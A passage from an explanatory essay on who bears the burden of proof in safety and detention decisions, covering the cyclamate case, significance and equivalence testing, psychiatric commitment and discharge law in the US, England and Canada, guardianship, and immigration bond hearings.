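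Combining several bounds also compounds their pessimism, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises. Suppose a machine fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed 30,000 independent trials, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate. Adding the ten bounds gives 1 in 1,000 for the machine. But if the machine failed that often, the chance of all ten parts passing every trial would be about e^(−30), which is practically zero. The correct bound for the machine is still about 1 in 10,000.

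### When a study finds "no significant difference"

Most safety studies compare a group exposed to a substance with a control group. Researchers usually report a P-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the substance had no effect. By convention they call a difference significant if P is below 0.05.

When the FDA's commissioner sent the cyclamate case back in 1979, he asked the parties to explain what they meant by a "negative" study. The FDA's final decision illustrates the dispute with two groups of 100 animals, one treated and one control. If five treated animals and no controls develop tumours, P is 0.03. If only four treated animals do, P is 0.061. If the substance did nothing, each tumour would be about equally likely to appear in either group, so the chance of all five appearing in the treated group would be roughly that of tossing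 five heads in a row, about 3%. For four tumours, it would be about 6%.

Abbott argued that a study could count against cyclamate only if its p-value was 0.05 or lower. It considered any other study negative and said the FDA could base approval on it, though it accepted that some negative studies deserved more weight than others. Under this rule, four tumours against none would have counted as evidence of safety, but five against none would have counted as evidence that cyclamate caused cancer. Abbott defended the 0.05 level as standard scientific practice and accused the FDA's food bureau of holding cyclamate to a stricter test than other additives.

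In the final decision, Goyan replied that the 0.05 level was a historical accident. Before computers, statisticians looked up significance in printed tables, which generally listed only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. One of Abbott's witnesses had conceded that the choice was arbitrary. Goyan thought the appropriate level depended on the consequences of a mistake. An engineer replacing a vital part of a moon rocket would want to be almost certain the new part was better, whereas a regulator who wrongly declared an additive safe would put a carcinogen on the market. He also objected that Abbott wanted to use biological considerations, such as how rare a tumour normally is, to dismiss significant results but never to support non-significant ones. Several studies had found slightly more bladder tumours in rats fed cyclamate. None of these differences was significant alone, but the tumours were rare in those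 strains and kept appearing across studies.

Goyan mistakenly read P = 0.03 as a 97% probability that the substance had caused the tumours. A P-value is calculated on the assumption that the substance is harmless, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. *Statistical significance tests* (Cox, 1982) describes the P-value as the probability of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis if we treated the observed data as just strong enough to reject it.

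The difference can be large. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 substances cause cancer, and researchers test each one in a study that has a 50% chance of detecting a carcinogen. They will get significant results for about 25 carcinogens and, at the 0.05 level, for about 48 of the 950 harmless substances. Only about a third of the substances with significant results are carcinogens. Goyan noted that the great majority of substances do not cause cancer in animal studies of this kind.

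He therefore overstated the evidence against cyclamate. Some of the results he cited were stronger than borderline, such as lung tumours in one strain of female mice at P = 0.003. But the researchers had looked at many combinations of strain, sex and organ, and some would produce low P-values by chance. The later studies that found no effect suggest that chance may explain these results.

Even so, Abbott was wrong to treat an insignificant result as evidence of safety, because a study can miss a real effect. Suppose that, in the same two groups of 100 animals, the controls never develop tumours and the substance gives tumours to one treated animal in 20. The result is significant only if at least five treated animals develop tumours, which happens about 56% of the time. If the substance gives tumours to only one animal in 100, the study will miss the effect more than 99% of the time.

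Some of the cyclamate studies were even less sensitive. One had only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 33 percentage points between the control and high-dose groups. Goyan compared such studies to a microscope too weak to show the object on the slide. He accepted only two of the cancer studies in the record as negative. A committee of the National Cancer Institute had said that cyclamate had "pushed the technology of carcinogenicity testing to its limit", and Abbott complained that the demands for more tests would never end. Goyan answered that the limits of the technology did not lessen Abbott's burden of proof.

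Medical researchers have mistaken a trial's failure to find a benefit for evidence that the treatment has none. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978) re-examined 71 trials that had reported no significant benefit. Fifty of them were so small that they had more than a 10% chance of missing a 50% improvement. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* objects to calling such trials "negative", because they have usually only failed to find a difference.

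Senn describes a related paradox: finding a difference shows that a trial could detect one, but finding none doesn't show whether it could. In animal cancer studies, researchers can partly get around this by giving a third group a known carcinogen. If those animals develop tumours, the study could at least have detected an effect of that size.

### Making harm the hypothesis to reject

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no difference and abandon that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. In legal terms, whoever alleges harm has the burden of proof, and the standard is high. Equivalence testing reverses the burden. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as harmless. They then assume the true difference is at least that large and conclude that the substance is safe only if the data rule this out. In practice,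 they calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies inside the margin.

| | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | No difference | A difference at least as large as the margin |
| Strong evidence against the assumption | Proves harm | Proves safety |
| Usual result of a very small study | Harm not proved | Safety not proved |

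The reversal also changes the incentives. A manufacturer is most likely to pass an ordinary test with a small, insensitive study, but it needs a large study to pass an equivalence test.

Cole and McBride (2004), in *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, applied both an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test to the dumping of 47,000 cubic metres of sand off New Plymouth, New Zealand. Divers counted seaweeds and large invertebrates at six reef sites in the path of the sand and six distant ones, before and after the dumping. Cole and McBride set the equivalence margin at half a standard deviation of the natural variability. After the dumping, the ordinary test showed no significant difference in the number of species or of individual organisms. The equivalence test did not prove safety, but the sites had also failed it before the dumping, so the later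 failure was little evidence that the sand had done damage.

Six sites per group were too few to prove the sand harmless. Cole and McBride calculated that even if the sand had no effect, a study would need 60 sites per group for a 70% chance of proving it, and 80 for about an 87% chance.

They also estimated the probability that the true difference after dumping lay inside the margin, at 76% for the number of species and 52% for the number of individuals. Both figures would satisfy the preponderance standard but not a 95% standard. So safety is hard to prove partly because of the standard scientists customarily use, and a reviewer applying Kaplan's formula might accept a lower one.

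The biostatistician Irwin Bross made the general argument in a 1985 *Biometrics* paper, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard*. Cole and McBride cite Bross when they show that a test that uses only ten samples and starts from an assumption of harm will almost always indicate an effect, even where there is none.

Beasley and Tamura calculated how many patients researchers need to show that a drug is harmful or safe. If nobody gets a condition without the drug, researchers need 7,905 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of proving that the drug causes it in one patient in 1,000. If one person in 1,000 has the condition anyway, they need about 180,000 to 228,000 patients in each group to prove that the drug does not raise this rate by 30% or more, depending on how strict the test is.

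This comparison exaggerates the asymmetry, because the two calculations assume different background rates. Harm is also hard to prove against a background of similar cases. If 0.5% of patients have the condition anyway and the drug raises this to 0.6%, Beasley and Tamura calculate that proving harm takes almost 88,000 patients per group. With a background rate of one in 1,000, it takes roughly as many patients to prove a 30% increase as to rule one out. Safety is harder to prove mainly because the applicant has to exclude small effects, while a small study can prove danger if the danger is large.

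The margin cannot be zero, because the study would then need an infinite number of patients, so somebody has to decide how much extra harm counts as none. In 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not cause heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the event rate on the drug to the rate on the control had to lie entirely below 1.3. Beasley, who has diabetes, considers the requirement an expensive obstacle to new drugs, but companies have met it, including the maker of empagliflozin. Under the less strict of Beasley and Tamura's tests, ruling out a 30% increase takes about 360 events. That requires about 360,000 patients if one in 1,000 has an event during the trial, but about 7,200 if one in 20 does.

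### People who stay locked up

Researchers can keep testing a banned sweetener on rats, but they cannot find out how a detained patient would behave in the community unless the patient is released.

Wrongful releases become visible, but wrongful restrictions usually do not. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes four cases in Albany, New York, in 1973 and 1974. Two men were arrested for killings after their release, one of them within a month. Another hanged himself in jail during his trial, and the fourth ranted at a court hearing for 20 minutes. A local newspaper asked whether the people running the state's psychiatric hospitals were qualified for their jobs. No newspaper could have reported on the patients who would have been harmless outside, since nobody could identify them. A psychiatrist who called every patient dangerous would occasionally keep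 a violent person confined and would never visibly make a mistake.

A court decision gave a rare chance to see what such patients would do. New York had kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital after his sentence expired in 1961. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state's procedure for keeping him there denied him equal protection of the law. The state then moved 967 patients in similar positions from two secure hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and the authorities considered them among the state's most dangerous mental patients.

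Steadman reports that 20% of the patients assaulted someone over the next four and a half years, including attacks that caused no injury. Only 24 of the 967 returned to a secure hospital. Of 98 patients released into the community at some point, 14 were violent there. Seven of them were arrested and seven returned to hospital.

These figures are good evidence that New York was keeping many people in maximum security who did not need it, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if the state had released everyone. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years about half the patients were still in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were in the community and 14% had died. Hospital staff decided whom to release and presumably chose the patients who seemed safest. The patients were also middle-aged by 1966, so a prediction of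 violence could have been right when the state first detained them but wrong by then. And the researchers relied on records, which would not include every assault.

A 20% rate of violence also doesn't settle whether the detentions were justified. By Kaplan's formula, detaining someone with a 20% chance of becoming violent makes sense if wrongful release is more than four times as bad as wrongful restriction. Steadman would probably have rejected that ratio for minor assaults, but others might accept it for serious ones.

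Some patients posed more risk than others. Of the 98 who reached the community, 36 were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record. Eleven of those 36 were violent, compared with three of the other 62. If the state had detained the 36, it would have prevented 11 of the 14 cases of violence, but it would also have held 25 people who did nothing violent. The same criteria would probably work less well for new patients, because the researchers chose the age limit and the cut-off for criminal history after seeing these results.

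Massachusetts courts provided a similar test when they released 49 patients, mostly sex offenders, against a clinical team's advice. About 35% of them committed another violent offence, compared with 8% of the patients the team had recommended for release. The team concluded that it could identify dangerous people. Steadman objects that some of the 49 had been free for more than a year longer than comparable patients in the other group, which gave them more time to offend. Even on the team's figures, its predictions were wrong for about 65% of the 49.

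Steadman also followed New York defendants whom courts had found unfit for trial. Psychiatrists had judged some of them dangerous and others not. Of those who later returned to the community, 13 of 96 in the "dangerous" group (14%) were arrested for a violent crime, as were 11 of 70 in the other group (16%). None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, and Steadman concluded that the predictions "were not accurate at all".

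That is Abbott's inference again. The groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference in arrest rates runs from about 13 percentage points lower in the "dangerous" group to about 9 points higher, so the psychiatrists may have had some skill that the study couldn't detect. In hospital, the "dangerous" group was somewhat more violent on every measure. But 83 of the 96 people in that group who reached the community were not arrested for a violent crime during the three years of the study.

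## Who must prove what before a psychiatric patient is discharged or legal capacity is restored?

In American law, who bears the burden of proof depends on whether a civil or a criminal court committed the psychiatric patient.

### Civil patients in the United States

Police in Texas arrested Frank Addington in December 1975 for threatening his mother, who then petitioned for his indefinite commitment to a state mental hospital. At a six-day trial, Addington admitted that he was mentally ill and accepted the state's evidence that he had threatened his parents, been involved in assaults in hospital and damaged property. He disputed only that he was probably dangerous. The judge told the jury that the evidence had to be "clear, unequivocal and convincing", and the jury found against Addington. He argued that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, while the Texas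 Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for civil commitment. It rejected the preponderance standard on reasoning that matches Kaplan's formula. A wrongful commitment could injure the individual far more than it could benefit the state, so the two should not share the risk of error equally. The Court also worried that a jury might commit somebody over a few isolated incidents, since everybody behaves oddly sometimes.

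The Court did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because doctors, family and friends continue to watch over a patient after commitment, which makes a mistake easier to correct than a wrongful conviction. It also thought that Blackstone's maxim did not carry over to hospitals, because a seriously ill person who goes without treatment may not benefit from the mistake as a guilty person who goes free does.

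The Court's remaining reason was practical. It doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that a patient is dangerous, because that depends on how psychiatrists interpret the facts. The FDA rejected much the same argument from Abbott in the cyclamate case. The outcomes may differ because failure to prove the case for cyclamate left Americans without a sweetener, while the Court thought that failure to prove dangerousness would leave many patients without care they desperately needed.

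*Addington* concerned commitment to hospital, and the rules for release could be quite different. In the District of Columbia in the early 1980s, the government had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a civil patient was both mentally ill and likely to cause injury. After 90 days the patient could ask a court for release, but had to prove, by a preponderance, that he or she was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. Suppose the probability that a patient is both ill and dangerous is 0.6. The government could not have committed this patient, because clear and convincing evidence requires a probability of about 0.75. But a patient already committed would be denied release, because the probability of being fit for release is only 0.4.

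The hospital's chief of service could also release a civil patient at any time by certifying recovery, so a patient could get out without winning in court. The Supreme Court described these release rules in 1983 but did not decide whether they were constitutional, because nobody in the case had challenged them.

### Patients acquitted by reason of insanity

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jones v. United States* (1983) began when Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, a crime with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Jones pleaded not guilty by reason of insanity, the government did not contest the plea, and he was automatically committed to St. Elizabeths, a public mental hospital. He was entitled to a hearing within 50 days and could request another every six months. At each hearing, he had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that he was no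 longer ill or no longer dangerous. After more than a year, Jones argued that the government should either release him or commit him again as a civil patient, with the burden of proof on the government.

Five of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Powell wrote for them that an insanity verdict establishes that the defendant committed a crime and did so because of mental illness. He reasoned that Congress could reasonably infer from this that the person was still ill and still dangerous. In effect, the verdict replaced the evidence the government would have had to produce in a civil patient's case.

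The majority also accepted a lower standard of proof for people like Jones. *Addington* had required strong evidence partly to protect people who were merely eccentric, and stealing is more than eccentricity. Jones had also raised the question of his insanity himself. If the government had to start a civil case after every insanity verdict, it would probably have to repeat much of the criminal trial. The one-year maximum sentence did not limit how long the hospital could keep Jones, because a sentence measures punishment and the hospital was not punishing him. It could keep him until he recovered or was no longer dangerous.

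Justice Brennan, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted that an acquittal might justify holding somebody for a limited period, but objected that the government would never have to prove its case. He wrote that an insanity verdict concerns one past moment, while commitment depends on the patient's present and future condition. The Court had not previously treated a past crime and a mental illness as enough, since both were present in Johnnie Baxstrom's case and New York lost. The only new element in *Jones* was the causal link between the illness and the crime, and Brennan knew of no evidence that crimes caused by mental illness are more likely to recur than other crimes by mentally ill people.

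Brennan also described how hard it is to prove recovery from inside a hospital. Patients who have lost their income cannot easily pay for an independent psychiatrist. Drugs can keep a patient calm, but that calm does not show how the patient would behave after stopping them. When St. Elizabeths found Jones fit for trial, he was taking 400 milligrams a day of Thorazine, an antipsychotic. By his first release hearing, about three months later, the dose was 900 milligrams, which a hospital psychologist called "sort of a heavy dose". The government's evidence that he had not recovered included testimony that he took little part in ward activities. Brennan thought the drug made it unlikely that Jones could take an active part in anything.

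The hospital produced most of the evidence in Jones's case and had an interest in the answer, the same problem as with the applicants for the Japanese reactors. It chose his treatment, observed him and testified against his release, so putting the burden on Jones required him to prove something he lacked the means to prove.

The majority pointed out that Jones had a history of attempted suicide and had been disruptive on a less secure ward. After an appeal ruling led to his release, he was back in hospital two weeks later as an emergency civil patient. Brennan replied that the government could use such facts at an ordinary commitment hearing, where it would probably win. This is a good reply, because if the government had enough evidence to carry the burden, it did not need the Court to remove it.

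Justice Stevens proposed a compromise in a separate dissent. The acquitted person would have to prove recovery until the maximum sentence for the crime had run out, and after that the state would have to justify further detention by clear and convincing evidence. The majority thought that limits based on sentences would be unworkable for crimes with indeterminate or life sentences, and it saw no connection between the length of a sentence and the time needed to recover. The majority was right about recovery, but one attempted theft also becomes weaker evidence of danger as time passes, and the majority's rule made no allowance for that.

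### A sane man who could not prove he was safe

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) limited *Jones*. Terry Foucha had entered a couple's home with a revolver and fired at police officers as he fled. A Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity in 1984 and sent him to a secure hospital. Under state law he could leave only by proving that he was not dangerous, even if he was no longer ill.

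In 1988 the hospital's superintendent recommended Foucha's release. A three-member panel reported no evidence of mental illness since his admission. A court-appointed doctor testified that Foucha had probably suffered from a temporary psychosis caused by drugs and was now in "good shape" mentally. But Foucha also had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease and thought untreatable, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor said he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha would not be dangerous, and the judge sent Foucha back to the hospital.

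Justice White stressed in the Supreme Court's opinion that no witness had said Foucha would be dangerous if released, and observed that the state had to prove nothing to keep him. Under Louisiana's rule, a doctor's unwillingness to certify that Foucha was harmless was enough to detain him indefinitely, even though a cautious doctor could decline to certify the same of many people who have never been psychiatric patients.

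The Court ruled against Louisiana by five votes to four. A state may hold an acquitted person in a mental hospital only while the person is both ill and dangerous, and Louisiana admitted that Foucha was no longer ill. If he had assaulted other patients, the state could prosecute him. Justice White, joined by three other justices, added that Louisiana released convicted criminals at the end of their sentences without asking them to prove they were safe, although many of them probably had personalities like Foucha's.

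Justice Kennedy answered that this was a criminal case. The state had proved the crime beyond reasonable doubt, a stricter test than any civil court applies, and in Kennedy's view it could then confine Foucha to protect the public. Foucha had been confined for less than a third of the maximum sentence for the crime. Justice Thomas was concerned about deceit, since a defendant gains by appearing ill at trial and well afterwards. He doubted that the public would tolerate an insanity defence that let a serial killer persuade one court that he was insane and the next that he was sane. This is a serious concern, but a state that suspects deception can contest the plea at trial. Louisiana had accepted that Foucha was insane at the time of the crime and did not claim a right to punish him.

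*Foucha* changed what must be true for detention to continue more than it changed who must prove it. Louisiana had conceded the question of illness, so the Court did not need to decide who loses when psychiatrists disagree about whether an acquitted patient has recovered. Justice O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, thought a state might be able to confine a sane but dangerous acquitted person under a narrower law, if the length and type of detention fitted the danger. In 2023, Louisiana prosecutors asked the Court to overrule *Foucha* or modify it substantially, at least for people whose conduct in hospital proves that they are still dangerous (Connick, Butler and Allemand, 2023).

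### The double negative in English law

Under the *Mental Health Act 1983* as Parliament first wrote it, an English tribunal had to discharge a patient detained for treatment if it was "satisfied" that the patient "is not then suffering" from a mental disorder that made detention appropriate. Since November 2001 it has had to discharge if it is "not satisfied" that the patient is suffering from one. The change also applies to the other main ground, that treatment is necessary for the patient's health or safety or to protect other people. The word "not" moved a few places to the left, and the outcome changed for one kind of case:

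| Tribunal's view of the grounds for detention | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied that they exist | No duty to discharge | No duty to discharge |
| Satisfied that one of them does not exist | Must discharge | Must discharge |
| Undecided | No duty to discharge | Must discharge |

For most patients the old rule was less strict than it looks, because section 72 of the Act also said that a tribunal "may in any case" order discharge. A tribunal in doubt could therefore still discharge the patient. Section 73 applied the same test to restricted patients, whom a criminal court has sent to hospital under an order that limits the usual routes to release, but it did not give the tribunal that discretion.

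In *R (H) v MHRT North and East London Region*, H was a restricted patient in a high-security hospital. In March 2000 a tribunal refused to discharge him because he was still hearing voices and, in its view, would stop taking his medication. In the Court of Appeal, the government conceded that a law requiring patients to disprove the grounds for their detention would breach the European Convention on Human Rights, but denied that the 1983 Act required this. According to Eldergill, its lawyers argued that the Act contained no rule on the burden of proof, that "not then suffering" merely described a patient to whom the original grounds for detention no longer applied, and that a burden of proof did not suit an inquisitorial tribunal.

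British courts must read statutes to fit the Convention where they can, even if that strains the language. Lord Phillips held that a duty to act when satisfied that something is absent could not be read as a duty to act when not satisfied that it is present. The court therefore made a declaration of incompatibility. Mental Health Law Online's *Mental Health Act 1983 (Remedial) Order 2001* records that ministers then amended the Act by an urgent order.

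The amendment gave patients more than the judgment required. Lord Phillips had said that the Convention requires reliable proof of mental disorder, but not proof of every condition that English law sets for admission, such as that treatment is likely to help. The formal declaration, issued a week later, said that a tribunal must be positively satisfied that all the criteria for detention are met, and the amending order followed the declaration.

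The old wording survives in two places. A tribunal normally discharges a restricted patient conditionally, which means the patient can be recalled to hospital. To discharge the patient absolutely, the tribunal must still be satisfied that liability to recall is no longer appropriate. Mental Health Law Online's *S72 text* shows that the old wording also remains for guardianship, under which a patient lives outside hospital but under another person's authority. A guardianship patient has a right to discharge only if the tribunal is satisfied that the patient is not mentally disordered or that guardianship is not necessary.

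Doubt can also work against a patient when the hospital has the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal described a man with schizophrenia who is well as long as he takes his medication, and whose doctors are unsure whether he will take it at home. It did not think that the Convention always required his discharge, and said that a tribunal should weigh his interests against the public's. The doctors' uncertainty is part of the risk. If they put the chance that he will stop taking his medication at 40%, the hospital has to persuade the tribunal that a 40% chance of relapse, with whatever harm would follow, is enough to justify detaining him, but it doesn't have to prove that he will stop.

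### Hutchison Reid

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Hutchison Reid v. United Kingdom* (2003) that the authorities must prove that a person meets the conditions for compulsory detention. No earlier case had ruled on the point directly, but the court considered it implicit in its case law. It found that Scotland had violated Reid's right to liberty by making him prove that he was untreatable.

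Cooper and Davis think that English courts have read too much into this ruling. They argue that the Scottish statute had the same defect as the old English one, so the ruling shows only that a patient must not lose because of a burden of proof, not that the hospital should bear one. They add that the older case on which *Reid* relied, *Winterwerp v. The Netherlands*, required reliable proof of the diagnosis but did not expressly require it of the future risk, which medical experts cannot testify about in the same way.

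The first argument is weaker than the second, because if the patient may not lose when the tribunal is undecided, the hospital must lose, whatever the law calls the rule. Mr Justice Munby came close to saying this in *R (AN) v. Mental Health Review Tribunal* (2005). He accepted that the detaining authority had to establish the criteria, but preferred to call this an "onus" or a "persuasive burden".

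In *AN*, the Court of Appeal also settled the standard of proof, which the 1983 Act had left open. A hospital has to prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. Lord Justice Richards reasoned that wrongly releasing a mentally ill person is also a very serious matter, and that such a person is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court had used the same phrase to explain why the standard should be lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The American court chose the middle standard and the English court the lowest, although they reasoned from similar premises. English patients nevertheless have an advantage over patients under the District of Columbia's old rules, because the hospital has to meet its standard again at every review.

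### The 2025 Act

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law on 18 December 2025, keeps the words "not satisfied" but changes what the hospital has to prove. To keep a patient for treatment, the hospital will have to show that "serious harm may be caused" to the patient or somebody else without treatment, and that treatment is necessary given "the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". The tribunal will have to consider explicitly both the severity and the probability of the harm, as in Kaplan's formula. The word "may" keeps the first test fairly easy to meet, so much will depend on how tribunals apply the second.

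The Act also ties the tribunal's decision to the conditions for renewing a detention. One of these is that the patient cannot get the necessary treatment without being detained, which the present grounds for discharge do not list separately. A hospital that has proved illness and risk could therefore still lose if the patient can get that treatment without being detained.

None of this was in force by the summer of 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* reports that a few other sections took effect on 18 February 2026, and that the government had given no timetable for most of the rest. Camden Council, which must train its staff for the changes, does not expect any substantial changes before 2027. One section already in force allows restricted patients who pose a risk of serious harm to others to leave hospital on conditions that still deprive them of their liberty.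 This gives tribunals another option between full detention and release.

### Canada's answer to the same wording

Canada's Criminal Code requires a review board to discharge a person found not criminally responsible if, in the board's opinion, the person "is not a significant threat to the safety of the public". In *Winko v. British Columbia* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a board in doubt must discharge the person without conditions. It did so even though the provision resembles the old English wording and seems to impose no duty to discharge when the board has no firm opinion.

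The majority thought that a presumption of danger would repeat an old prejudice against mentally ill people and raise serious problems under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also required a real risk of more than trivial harm from criminal conduct. A tiny chance of grave harm is not enough, whereas under Kaplan's formula a sufficiently grave harm could justify detention at almost any probability. The patient has no burden, and the board has to look for evidence on both sides.

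Parliament partly reversed this in 2014 for a small group. A court can now label some people who committed serious violent offences "high-risk", and they cannot be discharged while the label lasts. A court can remove the label only if it is satisfied that there is not a substantial likelihood of dangerous violence. This wording puts the "not" back where it was, so a court that remains in doubt leaves the label in place.

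### Getting legal capacity back

American courts can also restrict adults without putting them in hospital. If a court decides that an adult cannot manage their own affairs, it can appoint a guardian (a conservator, in California) to make some or all of their decisions. The arrangement usually has no end date, so it continues until somebody asks the court to end it.

In Texas, a court needs clear and convincing evidence of incapacity to appoint a guardian. To end the guardianship, it must find by a preponderance of the evidence that the person is no longer incapacitated, and the applicant normally has to supply a recent medical opinion. This produces the same gap as the District of Columbia's rules for civil patients. But Texas makes it easier to start the process of ending the restriction, because the person can write an informal letter to the judge, who must then appoint somebody to investigate.

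In Washington State, the person under guardianship has the burden of production. They must present prima facie evidence, meaning enough to justify ending the guardianship if nobody contradicts it. The burden of persuasion then falls on whoever defends the guardianship, and the court must end it unless they prove that grounds for a guardian still exist. California's rule favors the person more, because courts must end a conservatorship unless they find, by clear and convincing evidence, that the person still meets the criteria and that nothing less restrictive would be adequate.

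Even a light burden of production can be hard to meet under guardianship. The guardian may control the money needed to pay for a lawyer or a medical assessment, and may oppose the petition. A person whose guardian makes all the decisions also has few chances to show an ability to make them well, much as Jones had few to show how he would behave without Thorazine.

Many state courts have not kept reliable counts of guardianships, let alone of petitions to end them, so it is hard to say how often people seek restoration or how often courts grant it. A high success rate among petitions would not show that the system works well, because the rate would leave out people who have regained capacity but never ask for restoration.

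## Who must prove what before a detainee or prisoner is released?

The United States government may detain people while it tries to deport them. Under one statute, section 1226(a), it "may release" a detainee on bond, which is money the detainee forfeits by failing to appear in court. The statute does not specify who has to prove what at a bond hearing.

For decades the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the Justice Department that reviews immigration judges' decisions, presumed that people should be free while their cases were pending. In *Matter of Patel* (1976) it said that the government generally should not detain people without finding that they were a threat to national security or a poor bail risk. Congress rewrote much of immigration law in 1996 and required detention for many people with criminal records, but it changed section 1226(a) only by raising the minimum bond from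 $500 to $1,500.

The immigration service then issued regulations that let arresting officers release only detainees who showed that they were not dangerous and were likely to attend their hearings. The Board extended this rule to bond hearings in *Matter of Adeniji* (1999) and applied it again in *Matter of Guerra* (2006), while admitting that the statute did not contain this requirement. Under the Board's rule, the detainee must satisfy the immigration judge on both points, and the government doesn't have to prove anything, however long the case lasts.

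### The Red Notice

Ana Ruth Hernandez-Lara fled El Salvador in 2013 after a gang threatened to kill her. She settled in Portland, Maine, where she worked at a recycling plant. Immigration officers arrested her in September 2018. At her bond hearing, she presented evidence that she had no criminal record in either country and had close family in the United States.

The government produced a Red Notice, a request that El Salvador had sent through Interpol for police elsewhere to find and provisionally arrest her. It described the gang's activities and said she was wanted under an anti-terrorism law, but did not mention anything she had done. American police cannot arrest someone on a Red Notice alone. She denied belonging to the gang. Her brother had been a member, and she said the gang had wanted her to take over his duties.

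The immigration judge said it was unclear whether the accusation arose from gang rivalry, whether she was an innocent member, or whether someone had misidentified her. He told her that she had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she was not dangerous. He found that the Red Notice kept her from meeting that burden, and he denied bond.

In July 2019 a federal district court ordered a second hearing, at which the government had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she was dangerous or likely to flee. The judge from the first hearing held it within a week. The government relied on the same notice and added that she might flee because her asylum claim had so far failed. This time the judge released her on a $7,500 bond, after more than ten months in jail, and called the change in the burden of proof "outcome determinative".

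The standard of proof was high at both hearings, so a judge who could not tell what the notice meant would naturally rule against whichever side had the burden.

The government appealed, and in *Hernandez Lara v. Lyons* (2021) the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the second hearing. The court thought the Board's rule created a serious risk of mistakes. Detainees have no right to a government-paid lawyer, and the court cited research showing that only 14% of detained immigrants had a lawyer between 2007 and 2012. Another study found that the odds of getting bond were more than 3.5 times higher for detainees with lawyers, though this may be partly because lawyers choose stronger cases. Detainees often speak little English and can hardly collect evidence from jail, while the government can search police and immigration databases.

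The government answered that three levels of officials review each detention. The court replied that "loaded dice rolled three times are still loaded dice", since the detainee has the burden of proof each time. It also rejected the argument that detainees can end their detention at any time by agreeing to leave the country, because for a genuine asylum seeker leaving could mean death.

In a related case, the government argued that nobody properly in deportation proceedings can be wrongly detained, because the statute allows it to detain all of them. If that were right, the harm from wrongful restriction in Kaplan's formula would be zero, and any probability of danger would justify detention. The First Circuit pointed out that even under its own rules, the government releases people who prove that they are neither dangerous nor likely to flee. The court saw no other purpose for detaining them.

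The court accepted that detainees know more than the government about their own homes, jobs and families. It therefore required the government to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, but risk of flight only by a preponderance of the evidence.

### Fifteen months without the facts

Carlos Velasco Lopez came to the United States from Mexico at age four. In February 2018 police arrested him for drunk driving, and immigration officers detained him the next day. He also faced charges over a bar fight in which he denied taking part. An immigration judge denied bond that June, partly because of the outstanding charges.

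He could not get the bar-fight charges resolved because the immigration authorities failed four times to bring him to court. When they finally did, the court dismissed the charges. At a second bond hearing, in October, the judge asked for the charging document from the drunk-driving arrest. The document omitted his blood alcohol level and the officer's reason for stopping his car. The driving case had stalled because he was in detention, so he could produce little more. Under the Board's policy, gaps in the record count against the detainee, and the judge denied bond again.

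After 14 months in detention, Velasco Lopez asked a federal court to review his case. The court ordered a third hearing, at which the government had to prove that he was dangerous or likely to flee. It could not, and the judge released him on a $10,000 bond.

The Second Circuit upheld that order in *Velasco Lopez v. Decker* (2020). The government argued that it sometimes knows very little about a detainee. The court thought this excuse weakens as detention continues, because the government has time to investigate and the power to obtain records. The government already had a file on Velasco Lopez's schooling and family ties, which it had refused to give him. The court estimated that detaining him had cost taxpayers about $60,000.

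The two courts differ on when the burden moves. The First Circuit puts it on the government from the first hearing, while the Second Circuit required the government to justify Velasco Lopez's detention because it had gone on for so long, and declined to fix a number of months. The federal appeals courts for the Fourth and Ninth Circuits rejected challenges to the Board's rule in 2022. Who has the burden therefore depends partly on where the government holds the detainee. (A federal judge in Boston had already moved it for a whole class of detainees in *Brito v. Barr* in 2019.)

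### Detention without a bond hearing

Since July 2025 the government has argued that most people in Hernandez-Lara's position should not get a bond hearing. A different provision of the immigration statute requires officials to detain anyone who is "seeking admission" and is "not clearly and beyond a doubt entitled to be admitted". Every earlier administration applied this provision to people who had recently entered, according to Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026), but the Trump administration applies it to almost everyone without legal status, however long they have lived in the country.

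The Board adopted this reading in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* in September 2025. Under it, people who entered without inspection cannot get bond even with conclusive proof that they are harmless, so Hernandez-Lara would have stayed in jail whichever side had the burden of proof. The government charged people with entering without inspection in more than a million of the 1.76 million immigration cases it began in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the American Immigration Council's *BIA Decision Strips Immigration Judges of Bond Authority* (2026).

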